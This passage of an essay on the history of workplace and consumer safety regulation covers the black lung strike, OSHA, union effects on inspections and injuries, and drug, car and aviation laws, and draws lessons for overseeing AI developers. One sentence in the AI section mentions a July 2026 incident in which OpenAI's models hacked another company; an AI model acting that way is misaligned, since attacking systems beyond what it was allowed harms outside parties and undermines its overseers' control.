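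Bargaining power had a clearer effect on the terms of the laws. Fishback and Kantor's *The Political Process of Adopting Workers' Compensation* (2000) describes a dispute in Ohio, where employers wanted workers to pay 25% of the insurance premiums and the state labour federation wanted them to pay nothing. The federation's bill passed the Senate by 26 votes to one, but the governor threatened to veto it. The 1911 law set the workers' share at 10%, and within a few years employers agreed to pay the whole premium.

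Unions also disagreed among themselves. In Illinois, the Chicago Federation of Labor opposed compensation because it thought injured workers could win more in court, and that the threat of large awards would make employers prevent more accidents. The legislature passed both a compensation bill and the Chicago federation's liability bill, but the governor signed only the compensation bill.

Union members also kept more of the gains from the laws. Fishback and Kantor found that lower wages fully offset the higher accident benefits for non-union coal miners. Wages fell much less for unionised miners and building workers. Non-union workers could still be better off because they now had insurance that had been hard to buy, but they largely paid for it themselves through lower wages.

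Workers' compensation prevented fewer accidents than its supporters had hoped. Judson MacLaury, a historian at the US Department of Labor, writes in *The Job Safety Law of 1970* that low premiums meant a company saved little by improving its safety record. The case shows that employers and workers can agree on a law that benefits both, but it is weaker evidence that employers will willingly accept expensive precautions.

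### Farmington and the black lung strike

The strongest case for the claim is a 1969 strike by West Virginia coal miners, many of whom had black lung, a disabling and often fatal disease caused by coal dust. e-WV's *Black Lung Movement*, an article in the state's online encyclopedia, notes that three US Public Health Service studies between 1924 and 1945 did not lead to recognition of the disease, although Britain began compensating miners for it in 1943. Many American doctors considered "miners' asthma" normal and fairly harmless. From 1942, delegates at the miners' union conventions repeatedly asked their leaders to campaign for compensation, and the leaders put them off.

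On 20 November 1968 an explosion at a mine in Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 men. Officials and the union's president, Tony Boyle, defended the company on national television. A few local activists had already begun to meet about black lung, and in December they formed the Black Lung Association. They hired a lawyer to draft a state compensation bill, and sympathetic doctors toured the coalfields, showing diseased lungs to miners and their families.

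By mid-February 1969 the bill was stuck in committee. Joe Malay, a leader of the movement, recalled in Southern Exposure's *Too Sick to Work, Too Young to Die* (1984) that miners could not work all day and then drive to the capital to lobby, while the coal companies' lobbyists practically lived there. On 18 February miners in Raleigh County walked out. e-WV puts their number at 282, while *Black Lung Revolt in West Virginia*, a *Dissent* article, gives about 2,000 for the wider Beckley area. The strike spread as miners picketed one another's mines, and eventually more than 40,000 stopped work, shutting down coal mining across the state.

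The miners' union had not called the strike, and local officials denounced the strike's leaders as communists. The coal companies called the bill "galloping socialism" and blamed the lung disease on smoking and pollution. Miners crowded the galleries on 8 March as the legislature passed the bill, which made black lung eligible for compensation. The strikers stayed out to make sure the governor signed it.

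Participants disagreed about how much they had won. e-WV describes the final bill as stronger than the committee's version, but a legislator who had sided with the miners thought it largely "window-dressing". Another supporter at the miners' last rally said privately that it was "not worth the paper it's written on". Closing a whole industry was enough to win a law, but most of the strikers could not judge its details.

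Congress went further in 1969, when a new coal mine bill passed the Senate unanimously and the House by 389 votes to four, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2013). President Lyndon Johnson's administration had proposed a similar bill in 1968, but it died before the end of his term. President Richard Nixon threatened to veto the new bill over the cost of compensation, and about 1,200 miners went on strike in protest. He signed it on 30 December. Congress could probably have overridden a veto with majorities that large, so this second strike mattered less than the first.

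The Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act set the first national limit on the coal dust that miners breathe, at 3 milligrams per cubic metre of air. It also required:

- four federal inspections a year at every underground mine and two at every surface mine
- fines for all violations and criminal penalties for wilful ones
- better ventilation, roof support and methane detection, and electrical equipment that did not give off sparks
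- protection from dismissal for miners who reported dangers
- federal payments to miners disabled by black lung and to the widows of those who had died of it.

Inspectors could also close a mine if they found a life-threatening hazard.

These provisions help separate the effect of the explosion from that of the strike. An explosion is an obvious reason to control methane and sparks, but it does not explain why Congress paid people with a chronic disease, which had been the strikers' main demand. In *Digging Our Own Graves*, the sociologist Barbara Ellen Smith (2020) also credits the black lung movement with the dust limit. That link is less direct, because the miners first went on strike for a bill that dealt with compensation rather than prevention. Still, the movement had made dust a political issue, which decades of medical studies had not done.

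Ken Hechler, a West Virginia congressman who campaigned for the act, gives a broader explanation in e-WV's *Coal Mine Health and Safety Legislation*. He lists television coverage of Farmington, visits to Washington by miners and widows, testimony by the three doctors, the strike, and the work of congressional staff and an aide to the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader. Hechler was describing his own achievement, but the miners did need people who could turn their demands into a statute.

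Taxpayers, as well as the coal companies, paid for what the miners won, which may have made it easier for Congress to agree. The compensation programme soon cost nearly $1 billion a year, and e-WV reports that the federal treasury probably bore most of that cost into the 1980s.

### The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970

One year after the coal act, Congress extended federal safety rules to most other workplaces through the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which covered more than 55 million workers. It required the Labor Department to set standards, inspect workplaces and penalise employers who broke the rules, and it gave workers the right to request an inspection.

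In *The Origins of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970* (1982), the sociologist Patrick Donnelly attributes the law to ordinary workers who went on strike without their unions' approval. He first rejects several other explanations. Deaths per 100,000 workers fell from 21 in 1960 to 19 in 1967, so work was not becoming more dangerous. Workplace safety also got little publicity, with only seven articles listed in the New York Times index in 1967, the year Labor Department lawyers drafted the first bill. Union leaders had shown little interest, and the AFL-CIO's 24-page platform of 1964 gave the subject eleven sentences.

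Workers, however, were striking over safety. In 1965 more than 17,000 miners in three states walked out after a company dismissed five men for refusing to work in conditions they thought unsafe. That year, 12,000 Philadelphia truck drivers stopped work over a similar dispute and nearly closed the city's largest food chains. In Donnelly's account, these protests mattered because Johnson was unpopular and needed working-class votes in 1968. In January of that year he made job safety a national goal. His labour secretary, Willard Wirtz, learned only days beforehand how prominent the issue would be.

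MacLaury emphasises the role of officials instead. In 1966 the Labor Department and the health department were competing for control of a national safety programme. The following year it emerged that almost a hundred uranium miners had died of lung cancer and that up to a thousand more deaths were likely. In May 1967 Labor Secretary Wirtz imposed a strict radiation standard without waiting for other agencies to agree. According to MacLaury, this step decisively influenced the bill that followed. In a later paper, *Tragedy in the Uranium Mines* (1998), he credits the legislation to the progressive outlook of Johnson's administration.

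Donnelly's evidence that strikes influenced safety legislation is circumstantial. He shows that workers protested and that Johnson needed their votes, but he does not cite an official who connected the two. He notes that safety disputes accounted for at most 1.6% of strikes in any year of the 1960s. He uses this figure to show that unions neglected safety, but it also suggests that most strikers had other priorities. His largest example, a stoppage by 133,000 car workers in 1967, began when General Motors dismissed two men for refusing to prepare equipment for shipment to another plant. Safety complaints had led the company to move the work, but the men may have been at least as worried about losing it.

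The two accounts are largely compatible. MacLaury explains why the Labor Department had a bill ready, and Donnelly offers a plausible reason why Johnson promoted it in an election year. But even in Donnelly's account, workers had leverage over the president through their votes as well as their strikes.

Johnson's bill failed in 1968 after strong opposition from business groups and his decision not to run again. Nixon then proposed a weaker one, under which an independent board would set the standards and only flagrant violators would face penalties. The US Chamber of Commerce supported it, partly because it now thought some law was inevitable. Unions wanted the Labor Department in charge. A Senate attempt to substitute Nixon's version failed by two votes, and the eventual compromise let the department set standards and a separate commission hear appeals. Nixon signed the act on 29 December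 1970.

Supporters of the 1970 act gave up a provision to get it passed. The provision would have let the labour secretary close a plant where workers were in imminent danger. Coal inspectors had gained a similar power a year earlier. Mining was unusually dangerous, which may explain the difference, but miners had also just shown that they could shut down a state's coal industry. Most workers covered by the 1970 act had made no comparable threat.

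### Was conflict necessary or sufficient?

Workers' compensation shows that legislatures can pass a major labour law without a strike. The American law against white phosphorus matches is an even clearer example. Making the matches gave workers a disfiguring and sometimes fatal jaw disease, and MacLaury recounts that a 1910 government study of it shocked the public. In 1912 Congress taxed the matches so heavily that they could no longer be sold profitably, and the Diamond Match Company let its competitors use its patented substitute. Officials, public opinion and a cooperative company were enough to end the use of white phosphorus, though it must have helped that a safer product already existed.

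Conflict was not enough either. The Luddites risked their lives and got nothing from Parliament. The garment workers who struck in 1909 won contracts from most employers but could not get one from Triangle. The black lung strikers succeeded partly because the state did not suppress them and because many people outside the mines supported them.

When workers were not effectively organised, disasters often led to weak laws. In 1907 an explosion at Monongah, West Virginia, killed at least 361 miners, more than four times as many as died at Farmington. Congress responded by creating a Bureau of Mines, which Hechler says became more concerned with production. After an explosion killed 119 miners at West Frankfort, Illinois, in 1951, Congress passed a law so full of loopholes that President Harry Truman criticised it as he signed it. Farmington was the smallest of the three disasters and led to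 the strongest law. Television and a more active federal government may explain some of the difference, but only Farmington was followed by a strike on this scale, which sustained attention to the issue.

In the successful cases, the workers' pressure also mattered more for making legislators act than for extracting promises from individual employers. Legislation could outlast the workers' own organisation. The movement behind the black lung strike had practically dissolved by 1970, according to an organiser whom Southern Exposure interviewed, but the federal inspections and the dust limit remained in law.

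## Are safety rules enforced better where workers are organised?

Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, American workers can request a safety inspection and have a representative accompany the inspector. Workers with a union use these rights more, and inspectors cite more violations as a result. It is less clear that fewer people get hurt. The best evidence that unions prevent deaths comes from coal mines, and even there government inspections don't seem to fully explain the effect.

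### Close union elections

Dangerous workplaces may attract both unions and inspectors, so a simple comparison of union and non-union sites would be misleading. Sojourner and Yang (2022), in *Effects of Union Certification on Workplace-Safety Enforcement*, instead studied American workplaces that had voted on whether to have a union. A union needs more than half the votes to win the right to bargain for the staff. The study used a method called regression discontinuity to compare workplaces where the union narrowly won with those where it narrowly lost. These workplaces should otherwise be very similar, so if their records diverge after the vote, the union's victory is the likely cause.

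The basic model is

Y = τD + f(X) + δW + e,

where Y is an outcome such as inspections per year, X is the union's share of the vote, and D is 1 if the union won and 0 if it lost. The function f allows the outcome to change smoothly as the vote share rises, W is the workplace's record before the vote, and e is everything else. The effect of winning is τ, the sudden jump in the outcome at 50%.

Sojourner and Yang matched 31,052 private workplaces that held union elections between 1985 and 2009 to the records of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal safety inspectorate. Their main estimates use only the closer elections, which for inspections means the 13,830 workplaces where the union received between 35% and 65% of the vote.

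| Outcome | Estimated effect of a narrow union win | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections per 1,000 workplaces a year | 7.2 more | 0.6 to 13.9 |
| Share of inspections with a union representative present | 27 percentage points higher | about 20 to 34 |
| Violations cited per 100 workplaces a year | 2.2 more | about 0.3 to 4.1 |
| Penalties per workplace a year | $139 more | about zero to $280 |

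The average workplace in the sample had a 3% chance of an inspection each year, so the first estimate is an increase of about a quarter. Before the elections, union representatives had attended only 2% of inspections.

OSHA schedules some inspections centrally and carries out others in response to complaints. The whole increase after a union win came from complaint inspections. Scheduled inspections did not change, and because OSHA does not consider unions when it schedules them, a change would have suggested a flaw in the comparison. The extra complaints don't seem to have been frivolous, since inspectors were about as likely to find a violation whether or not the union had won. When they found violations, they tended to cite more of them, or more serious ones, at the unionised workplaces.

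The design has some weaknesses. If chance alone decided close elections, the number of elections at each vote share should change smoothly around 50%, but it changes abruptly there. Employers and unions may have altered some close results through legal challenges. Sojourner and Yang therefore controlled for each workplace's earlier record, and got similar results when they left out the closest votes. The extra enforcement also appears only where the union won 50 to 55% of the vote, which is harder to explain. They suggest that unions with more support may have other ways to improve safety. This would fit the theory of bargaining power, because a union that can get a hazard fixed by threatening a strike doesn't need an inspector. But they did not test this idea, and the effect appears in the range where manipulation is most likely.

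Only about half of the unions that win an election go on to sign a first contract, so the estimates may understate what an established union can do.

### Do inspections prevent injuries?

More inspections are useful only if they make work safer. Li and Singleton (2019), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, studied an OSHA programme that began in 1999 and prioritised workplaces with injury rates above a cutoff. Workplaces just above the cutoff were 22.7 percentage points more likely to have a scheduled inspection than those just below it. Because inspectors did not reach every workplace above the cutoff, they estimated the effect of an inspection by dividing the difference in later injuries by the difference in inspections.

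They estimated that an inspection reduced cases causing time off work, restricted duties or a transfer to another job by about 1.8 a year per 100 full-time workers, or roughly 20%. The effect appeared only in the first calendar year after the inspection cycle, and they found no clear change in the total number of recorded cases. Their estimates apply to workplaces with unusually high injury rates, and a safer workplace might gain less.

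Li and Singleton also compared union and non-union workplaces. They estimated that inspections reduced cases by 3.5 per 100 workers at workplaces with a union and 1.4 at those without one, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that unions made inspections more effective.

Other evidence on whether inspections improve safety is mixed. Li and Singleton describe a California experiment in which inspections, assigned at random among 409 high-risk workplaces, reduced injuries by 9.4%. However, a summary from Temple University reports that a 2013 Cochrane review, which pooled the available studies, found uncertain evidence that inspections improve safety.

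Even the 20% estimate implies only a tiny direct benefit from a narrow union win. An extra 7.2 inspections per 1,000 workplaces, each cutting serious injuries by 20% for one year, would lower the average injury rate by about 0.14%. The added penalties are also too small to matter much, since $139 a year would pay for very few safety improvements.

### Injuries after a union wins

Sojourner and Yang found that reported injuries rose slightly after a union won, by an amount that could easily be chance. In an earlier version for the Labor Department, *Effects of Unionization on Workplace Safety*, Sojourner (2014) examined deaths and could not tell whether unions made little difference or the data were too noisy to reveal an effect. OSHA's files contain fewer than half of the workplace deaths recorded in a more complete federal census.

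Li, Rohlin and Singleton (2022), in *Labor Unions and Workplace Safety*, also compared close union elections, using better accident data. They found no detectable effect on the average accident rate. Rates did shift downwards among workplaces with fewer than two cases per 100 workers a year, especially in manufacturing and where the union represented more people. Their results for the most dangerous workplaces were inconclusive.

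Unions also affect which injuries are recorded. Many American businesses must send OSHA a summary of their injuries but often fail to do so, and researchers writing in The American Prospect (2023) found that unions increase compliance. Under-reporting at non-union workplaces may explain why studies that use different measures seem to disagree. Donado, an economist who followed individual workers over time, found that union members reported more nonfatal injuries than non-members. Fixed differences between individuals accounted for about 40% of the gap, but no explanation reversed it. Zoorob looked at deaths, which are much harder to hide, and found that lower unionisation went with higher death rates.

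### Coal mines

Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, tested this explanation by comparing injuries at 2,635 underground American coal mines between 1993 and 2010. Of these mines, 355 had a union for at least part of that time. Her estimates allow for hours worked and for each mine's size, age, productivity, district and past record of injuries and penalties.

Union mines had 14 to 32% fewer traumatic injuries and 29 to 83% fewer deaths than non-union mines. The range for deaths is wide because they were rare, with 353 in the whole sample. Yet union mines reported about 15% more injuries overall.

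Morantz trusts the figures for deaths and traumatic injuries more than those for total injuries. She defines traumatic injuries as sudden, visible damage such as fractures, burns and amputations, and includes deaths. Identifying other injuries, such as strain from repeated movements, often depends on the miner's own account, and a non-union miner who fears dismissal may not mention them. If non-union mines under-report, union mines should compare best on deaths, then on traumatic injuries, then on total injuries, and worst on nontraumatic injuries. Her main estimates follow that order, with union mines having 65% fewer deaths, 24% fewer traumatic injuries, 15% more total injuries and 35% more nontraumatic injuries.

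The study has no equivalent of a close election, so other differences between the mines could explain some of the gap. Most researchers think that dangerous mines are more likely to unionise, which would hide some of a union's benefit. But operators who neglect safety might work harder to keep unions out, which would exaggerate the benefit. Morantz also examined 164 mines that gained or lost a union. Deaths were still about 60% lower with a union, but the difference in traumatic injuries was no longer statistically significant. She gives this test little weight because more than half of these mines went through a major disruption around the same time, such as a change of owner or a collapse in production. The test is still a reason to be less confident about the injury figure.

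Earlier studies had found no benefit from unions after the 1969 coal act. Two studies of the mid-1970s found more disabling injuries at union mines. In 1982 the National Research Council found that the gaps disappeared when it used a more reliable injury measure and accounted for mine size, and it concluded that unions made no difference. In 1984 Appleton and Baker studied 213 mines in Kentucky and Virginia and found that union mines had more injuries, including serious ones. They suggested that the union's system for bidding on jobs, or lower motivation among its members, might be responsible.

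Poor data may explain some of these results, because mines reported accidents unreliably before 1978. But when Morantz applied a method like Appleton and Baker's to her own data, she got results similar to her main findings, so their method was probably not the main problem. She thinks the benefit may be recent. The difference in traumatic injuries was small and statistically insignificant from 1993 to 1998, then exceeded 30%.

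Bargaining power alone does not explain this timing. Strikes were frequent in the 1970s, with 414 at soft-coal mines in 1978 alone, but researchers found no safety benefit from unions in that decade. The benefit grew while the share of underground mines with a union fell from 18.4% in 1993 to 8.9% in 2010. Morantz thinks the most promising explanation is that the union began training its safety committees properly in the 1980s, and that this training took years to have an effect. She adds that the conflict of the 1970s probably made it harder for unions to improve safety. Miners had used their power to win legal rights in 1969, but they also needed experienced people to use those rights well.

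Government inspectors probably account for only part of the safety benefit of unions. Their regular visits do not depend on complaints. Morantz (2011), in *Does Unionization Strengthen Regulatory Enforcement?*, found that inspectors spent more hours at union mines and proposed higher fines for serious violations there, but did not cite more violations in total. The extra hours and higher fines were mostly at small mines, whereas the safety advantage of union mines was greatest among large ones.

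The union's own safety committees may explain more of the safety advantage. They inspect mines and train miners, and a contract with coal operators lets them shut down a dangerous section of a mine in extreme cases. This uses bargaining power more directly than a complaint does, because the committee can stop production without waiting for the government. However, Morantz did not measure how much this power contributed.

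### How organised workers help inspectors

Outside mining, enforcement depends heavily on complaints. About a quarter of the 35,820 inspections federal OSHA carried out in fiscal year 2015 followed an employee complaint. The Los Angeles Times (2025) cites an AFL-CIO estimate that California's inspectors would need more than 200 years to visit every job site in the state. The federation has an interest in publicising the figure, but a former head of the state's safety agency agreed that the system has to rely on workers coming forward.

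To make a useful complaint, a worker has to know what the law requires and believe that speaking up is safe. Unions teach members their rights and help protect them from retaliation. During an inspection, an experienced union representative can also point out hazards that the inspector would miss.

Injuries can rise when workers become afraid to complain. In *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide*, Grittner and Johnson (2021) found that as counties joined Secure Communities, an immigration enforcement programme, complaints to safety regulators fell at workplaces with Hispanic workers, and injuries rose. They conclude that employers put less into safety because they expected fewer complaints. If so, complaints prevent more injuries than the earlier 0.14% calculation implies, since employers who expect them may fix hazards before anyone calls an inspector.

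Relying on complaints can also send inspectors to the wrong places, so the workers in most danger may get the least protection. In an earlier draft, Grittner and Johnson report that more hazardous workplaces usually generate more complaints, but that the pattern reverses where a larger share of the staff is Hispanic.

Workers also need the government to keep the rules in force. Documented's *One Year After Trump Vowed to Make America Great Again* (2026) reports that the Labor Department is loosening 63 workplace rules. Under one proposal, employers would no longer have to record musculoskeletal injuries, so a union could not report an employer for leaving them out.

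### Which conditions apply to AI companies?

Like workers who complain to OSHA, employees who know that an AI developer skipped a required test may fear for their jobs if they report it. They could tell an outside assessor which records to ask for.

But there are so few frontier developers that a regulator could inspect them all regularly, as the government does with coal mines, instead of relying on complaints to decide which to visit. If the mines are a good guide, organised staff might then contribute most through trained people inside the company with the authority to stop dangerous work. The equivalent of a mine safety committee would be a staff committee with a contractual right to halt a training run or a release.

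For a complaint to work, there also has to be an agency that can inspect the workplace. Where no agency has powers like OSHA's over AI developers, staff who discover a violation have to rely on strikes, resignations or publicity.

It would be much harder to measure whether any of this worked. Some AI failures are obvious, such as the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models hacked another company. But if a developer skips a test for whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon, nobody may be hurt for years, or ever. Morantz could check unreliable injury reports against deaths, but a researcher comparing AI developers would usually have no such check. Counting reported incidents could make the developer with the most candid staff look the most dangerous, because they would report more of what went wrong.

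A miners' safety committee protects the miners themselves, but most of the people an AI model might harm work outside the company that developed it. Schauf and Schoonjans (2022), in *Better Safe than Sorry*, found that American factories recycled and treated less toxic waste after their workers narrowly voted to unionise. Recycling and treating this waste can reduce pollution, but the work is dangerous for staff. The finding suggests that organised workers may put their own safety first when it conflicts with other people's, though it does not show that pollution increased.

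## How did consumers get safe drugs, cars and aircraft?

People who bought medicines, cars and airline tickets lacked the advantages of a miners' union. There were millions of them, most had never met, and Olson's theory predicts that such groups will rarely organise. Yet the United States has regulated the safety of civil aircraft since 1926, required evidence that new drugs are safe since 1938 and set national safety standards for cars since 1966. If bargaining power is the main cause of safety rules, it should explain at least some of these laws.

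### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 drug law

In 1937 an American company could legally sell a poisonous medicine without testing it. The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 dealt mainly with adulteration and labels. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforced it, wanted a stronger law, and journalists and consumer organisations helped push a reluctant Congress, according to FDA's *The 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*. The agency exhibited harmful products that were legal to sell, and a reporter named the exhibit "The American Chamber of Horrors". The bill for a stronger law still sat in Congress for five years.

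In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company's chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, and sent out 633 shipments. Medical journals had already reported that the solvent could destroy the kidneys. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* reports that the mixture killed 105 people, including 34 children.

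The FDA assigned almost its entire field force of 239 to the search and recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons. It could act only because the word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, which it did not, so the agency could charge Massengill with misbranding. If the company had called it a "solution", the FDA could not have brought a charge. Walter Campbell, the FDA's commissioner, used this absurdity to argue for a new law. President Franklin Roosevelt signed the bill on 25 June 1938, with a new section that required companies to show that a drug was safe before they sold it.

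The victims' families had no leverage over Massengill or Congress, so the deaths explain the law's passage much better than the families' bargaining power does. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) says scholars commonly observe that regulatory laws follow tragedies. But a tragedy was not always enough. Campbell pointed out that another new drug, dinitrophenol, had been killing and blinding people for years while the bill made no progress. The Elixir deaths were sudden, many of the victims were children, and officials were ready to explain which gap in the law had allowed the deaths.

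### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee started investigating the drug industry in 1959 because he thought its prices were too high. During his hearings a former drug company executive complained about misleading advertisements and said some of the products didn't work. In 1961 Kefauver introduced a bill that would require proof of effectiveness and give the FDA more control over drug trials. The industry, the American Medical Association and many medical researchers opposed it, and the White House did not support it at first, according to agency historian John Swann in the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. In the early summer of 1962 Kefauver's opponents gutted the bill at a secret meeting.

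In September 1960, Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, received an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative marketed in more than 40 countries. Under the 1938 law, the application would take effect automatically if the agency did not act within 60 days. Kelsey thought the evidence was closer to testimonials than to clinical research, and sent the application back as incomplete. The applicant, the William S. Merrell Company, complained to her superiors, who backed her. In early 1961 she learned of a British report linking the drug to nerve damage. She had studied how drugs reach the fetus, and asked for evidence that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy.

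Late that year, doctors in Germany and Australia independently linked thalidomide to stunted or missing limbs in newborns. The drug caused 8,000 to 10,000 cases of birth defects worldwide. In the United States, Merrell had supplied it to more than 1,000 doctors in what it called an investigation, and they gave it to as many as 20,000 patients. Swann counts about 17 affected American newborns, about ten of them through Merrell's programme.

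Even this did not immediately save Kefauver's bill. Helen Taussig, a cardiologist who had seen the injuries in Europe, described them to Congress in the spring of 1962, but the press ran only a couple of reports. Kefauver's staff then took Kelsey's story to the Washington Post, which published it on 15 July. Morton Mintz, who wrote the article, recalled in Nieman Reports that it "transformed Capitol Hill". Both houses passed the bill unanimously, and President John F. Kennedy signed it in October. Time's *Medicine* (1962) credited the bill's passage to national shock rather than to Kefauver's three-year investigation.

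Shock over thalidomide explains more about why Congress passed the law than about what the law required. Thalidomide was unsafe, and Kelsey had already been able to keep it off the market for lack of safety evidence. The most important new requirement, that a drug must also work, came from Kefauver's hearings. Other provisions, such as closer supervision of trials and informed consent for the patients in them, were more directly connected to what Merrell had done. Kefauver did not get the lower prices he had originally wanted. Mintz says Congress rejected only the pricing proposals, which the industry disliked far more than the safety rules.

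The US response to thalidomide is close to a pure case of what Wilson called entrepreneurial politics. Most of the families the drug harmed lived abroad and could not vote for anyone in Congress. A senator, his staff, a reporter and a stubborn official pushed for safer drugs.

### General Motors, Ralph Nader and the seat belt

In 1965 a young lawyer, Ralph Nader, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused car makers of selling cars they knew were dangerous. General Motors hired private detectives to look into his personal life. When this became public, its president, James Roche, had to apologise to Nader at a Senate hearing in March 1966. Later that year Congress unanimously passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which authorised federal safety standards for cars and created the agency now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

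Nader had no organised membership in 1966 and could not have stopped General Motors from selling cars. General Motors contributed much more to his sudden influence than any bargaining power of his own did. He also had allies with a financial interest. *The Seat-Belt Story* (LSU Center for Public Health Law, 2001) lists the insurance industry alongside him among the groups behind the act.

One of the first federal standards required seat belts in all new cars from January 1968, but few people wore them. NHTSA wanted air bags or other automatic protection. When these were delayed, it required new cars without automatic protection to have an ignition interlock from August 1973 as an interim measure. The interlock stopped the engine from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts.

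The seat belt interlock worked, at least at first. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) cites a study of 19 cities in which belt use was about 28% in 1973 models, which had only a buzzer and light, and 67% in 1974 models with the interlock. Belts reduce the risk of death for people in front seats by about 45%. If the new wearers were typical, the increase would have cut front-seat deaths in those cars by about a fifth.

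Many drivers hated the interlock. NHTSA had barely tested the device on the public, and in the one earlier study it had funded, a third of the drivers said they would disconnect such a system in their own cars. Ed Bobit, a trade magazine editor, predicted in October 1973 that most managers of company cars would soon agree with his headline, *Screw Nader*. According to the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, Congress received more letters about the interlock than about the "Saturday Night Massacre", President Nixon's removal of the Watergate special prosecutor.

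In October 1974 Congress prohibited NHTSA from requiring seat-belt interlocks, or any buzzer that lasted longer than eight seconds. The Transportation Research Board describes a later test in rental cars, in which 13.1% of drivers with the permitted eight-second reminder wore their belts, compared with 12.8% of those with no reminder. The restriction was still in force thirty years after it passed.

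Drivers were as scattered as the patients of 1937, but they noticed the interlock without an investigation because they encountered it whenever they started the car. The people whose lives it would save did not know it would save them. Still, the public did not oppose every safety measure. In a 1978 survey, Americans preferred automatic crash protection by two to one over rules requiring people to wear seat belts.

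Car makers eventually helped to bring back pressure on drivers to wear seat belts. In 1984 Elizabeth Dole, the transportation secretary, ordered them to phase in air bags or automatic belts, but offered to drop the requirement if states covering two-thirds of the population passed suitable belt laws. The industry lobbied hard for those laws. By 1992, 42 states had one, and belt use had risen from 14% to 62%. The laws did not meet Dole's condition in time, so Americans got automatic protection as well. A government official, rather than consumers, held this leverage over the industry, and it worked as Nash's theory suggests, by making the companies' alternative worse.

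### Why airlines wanted regulation

Unlike Massengill, airlines and aircraft makers had customers who already thought the product was dangerous. Downs, in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, describes an airline industry with a sceptical public, inadequate aircraft, no liability insurance and hardly any airports or marked routes. According to the FAA, today's federal aviation regulator, the industry's leaders urged Congress to act because they believed that flying could not otherwise reach its commercial potential. Herbert Hoover, the commerce secretary, called aviation the only industry that wanted the government to regulate it. Downs thinks he exaggerated. Several earlier bills had failed, partly because companies distrusted one another and could not agree on what to ask for.

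William MacCracken, a lawyer and aviation enthusiast, wrote much of the House bill and then became the first regulator. According to FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, his rules required licences for commercial pilots and for aircraft that crossed state lines, with a $500 fine for failing to apply. In return, the act had the government build beacons and map routes for the industry, so the companies' support does not show how much safety regulation they would have accepted without these benefits.

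Passengers who took the train instead of flying cost the airlines money. They also avoided Olson's free-rider problem, since someone who is afraid of crashing gains by staying on the ground whatever everyone else does. Hirschman would call this exit. But an airline can win back frightened customers by having fewer crashes or by making sure they hear less about them, and the industry tried both.

The 1926 act told the Commerce Department to publish the causes of accidents. *The "Rock"* (Johnson, 2000) recounts that MacCracken began by releasing detailed reports, then switched to half-yearly statistics after the industry protested. Officials sometimes gave their findings to the airline but not to the victims' families. After a crash near Kansas City in January 1930, company employees destroyed the wreckage and threatened photographers. A federal inspector had allowed them to dismantle it, explaining,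 "We are trying to sell aviation to the public."

Senators and newspapers began attacking the department's secrecy about accidents in September 1929, and in May 1930 the Senate voted 42 to 23 to demand the causes of every accident since 1926. The argument then died down for most of a year. The department kept its policy until a crash in Kansas on 31 March 1931 killed Knute Rockne, the country's most famous football coach, and seven others. The department issued an explanation within three days and a different one five days later. In 1934 Congress gave investigators the power to summon witnesses and publish their findings, but barred the use of those findings in lawsuits.

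### Culpepper on public attention

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper offers a general explanation for reversals like these. He writes in *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010), the closing chapter of *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), that "business power goes down as political salience goes up." The book argues that when the public ignores an issue, organised managers usually get the rules they want, more through skilled lobbying and legislators' deference to their expertise than through campaign donations. Once voters are watching, politicians have a reason to stop deferring.

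Culpepper studied rules about corporate takeovers and executive pay, mostly in Europe and Japan, but the 1962 drug bill also fits his argument. Kefauver's opponents gutted the bill in private, then lost a unanimous public vote a few months later, even though patients had not organised in the meantime. The accident reports followed a similar course, but public pressure took much longer to succeed.

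Public attention is a poor guide to danger, however. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), Culpepper notes that the public can follow only a few issues at once, and that the media cover what editors think people want to hear about. A crash in California had killed sixteen people a year before Rockne died, but it did not end the secrecy. Well-organised unions, like companies, can also do better when the public is not paying attention, as the article's discussion of Denmark shows.

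The interlock is harder to explain with Culpepper's theory. Public attention was intense, but a safety agency that had relied on its own expertise lost. The theory concerns how much influence business has over the rules, and it does not predict that voters will want safer ones.

### What happened after the headlines faded

An agency can survive after the anger that created it fades, but stop doing its job. Critics call an agency captured when it comes to serve the companies it regulates. The early aviation regulator was vulnerable to capture from the start because Congress had told it to promote flying as well as police it. Clarence Young, who succeeded MacCracken, said publicly that the purpose of the 1926 act was "to foster aviation".

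Whether drug companies captured the FDA is more disputed. Mintz thinks something close to capture happened. In his account, congressional committees watched the agency closely from the mid-1960s through much of the 1980s, then lost interest. In 1992 Congress let companies pay fees to speed up the review of new drugs. Over the decade ending in 2002, companies withdrew 13 dangerous drugs after many hundreds of deaths, and an investigation by the Los Angeles Times found that the agency had become the industry's partner. An article in the magazine Distillations argues that Congress repeatedly gave the FDA new duties without the money for staff to carry them out, so the agency turned to the companies for help.

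The withdrawals are weaker evidence than they seem, because even an honest agency would let through more harmful drugs, along with more useful ones, if it approved drugs faster. Still, the fees and the lapse in oversight attracted few headlines, and Culpepper would expect companies to do well under those conditions.

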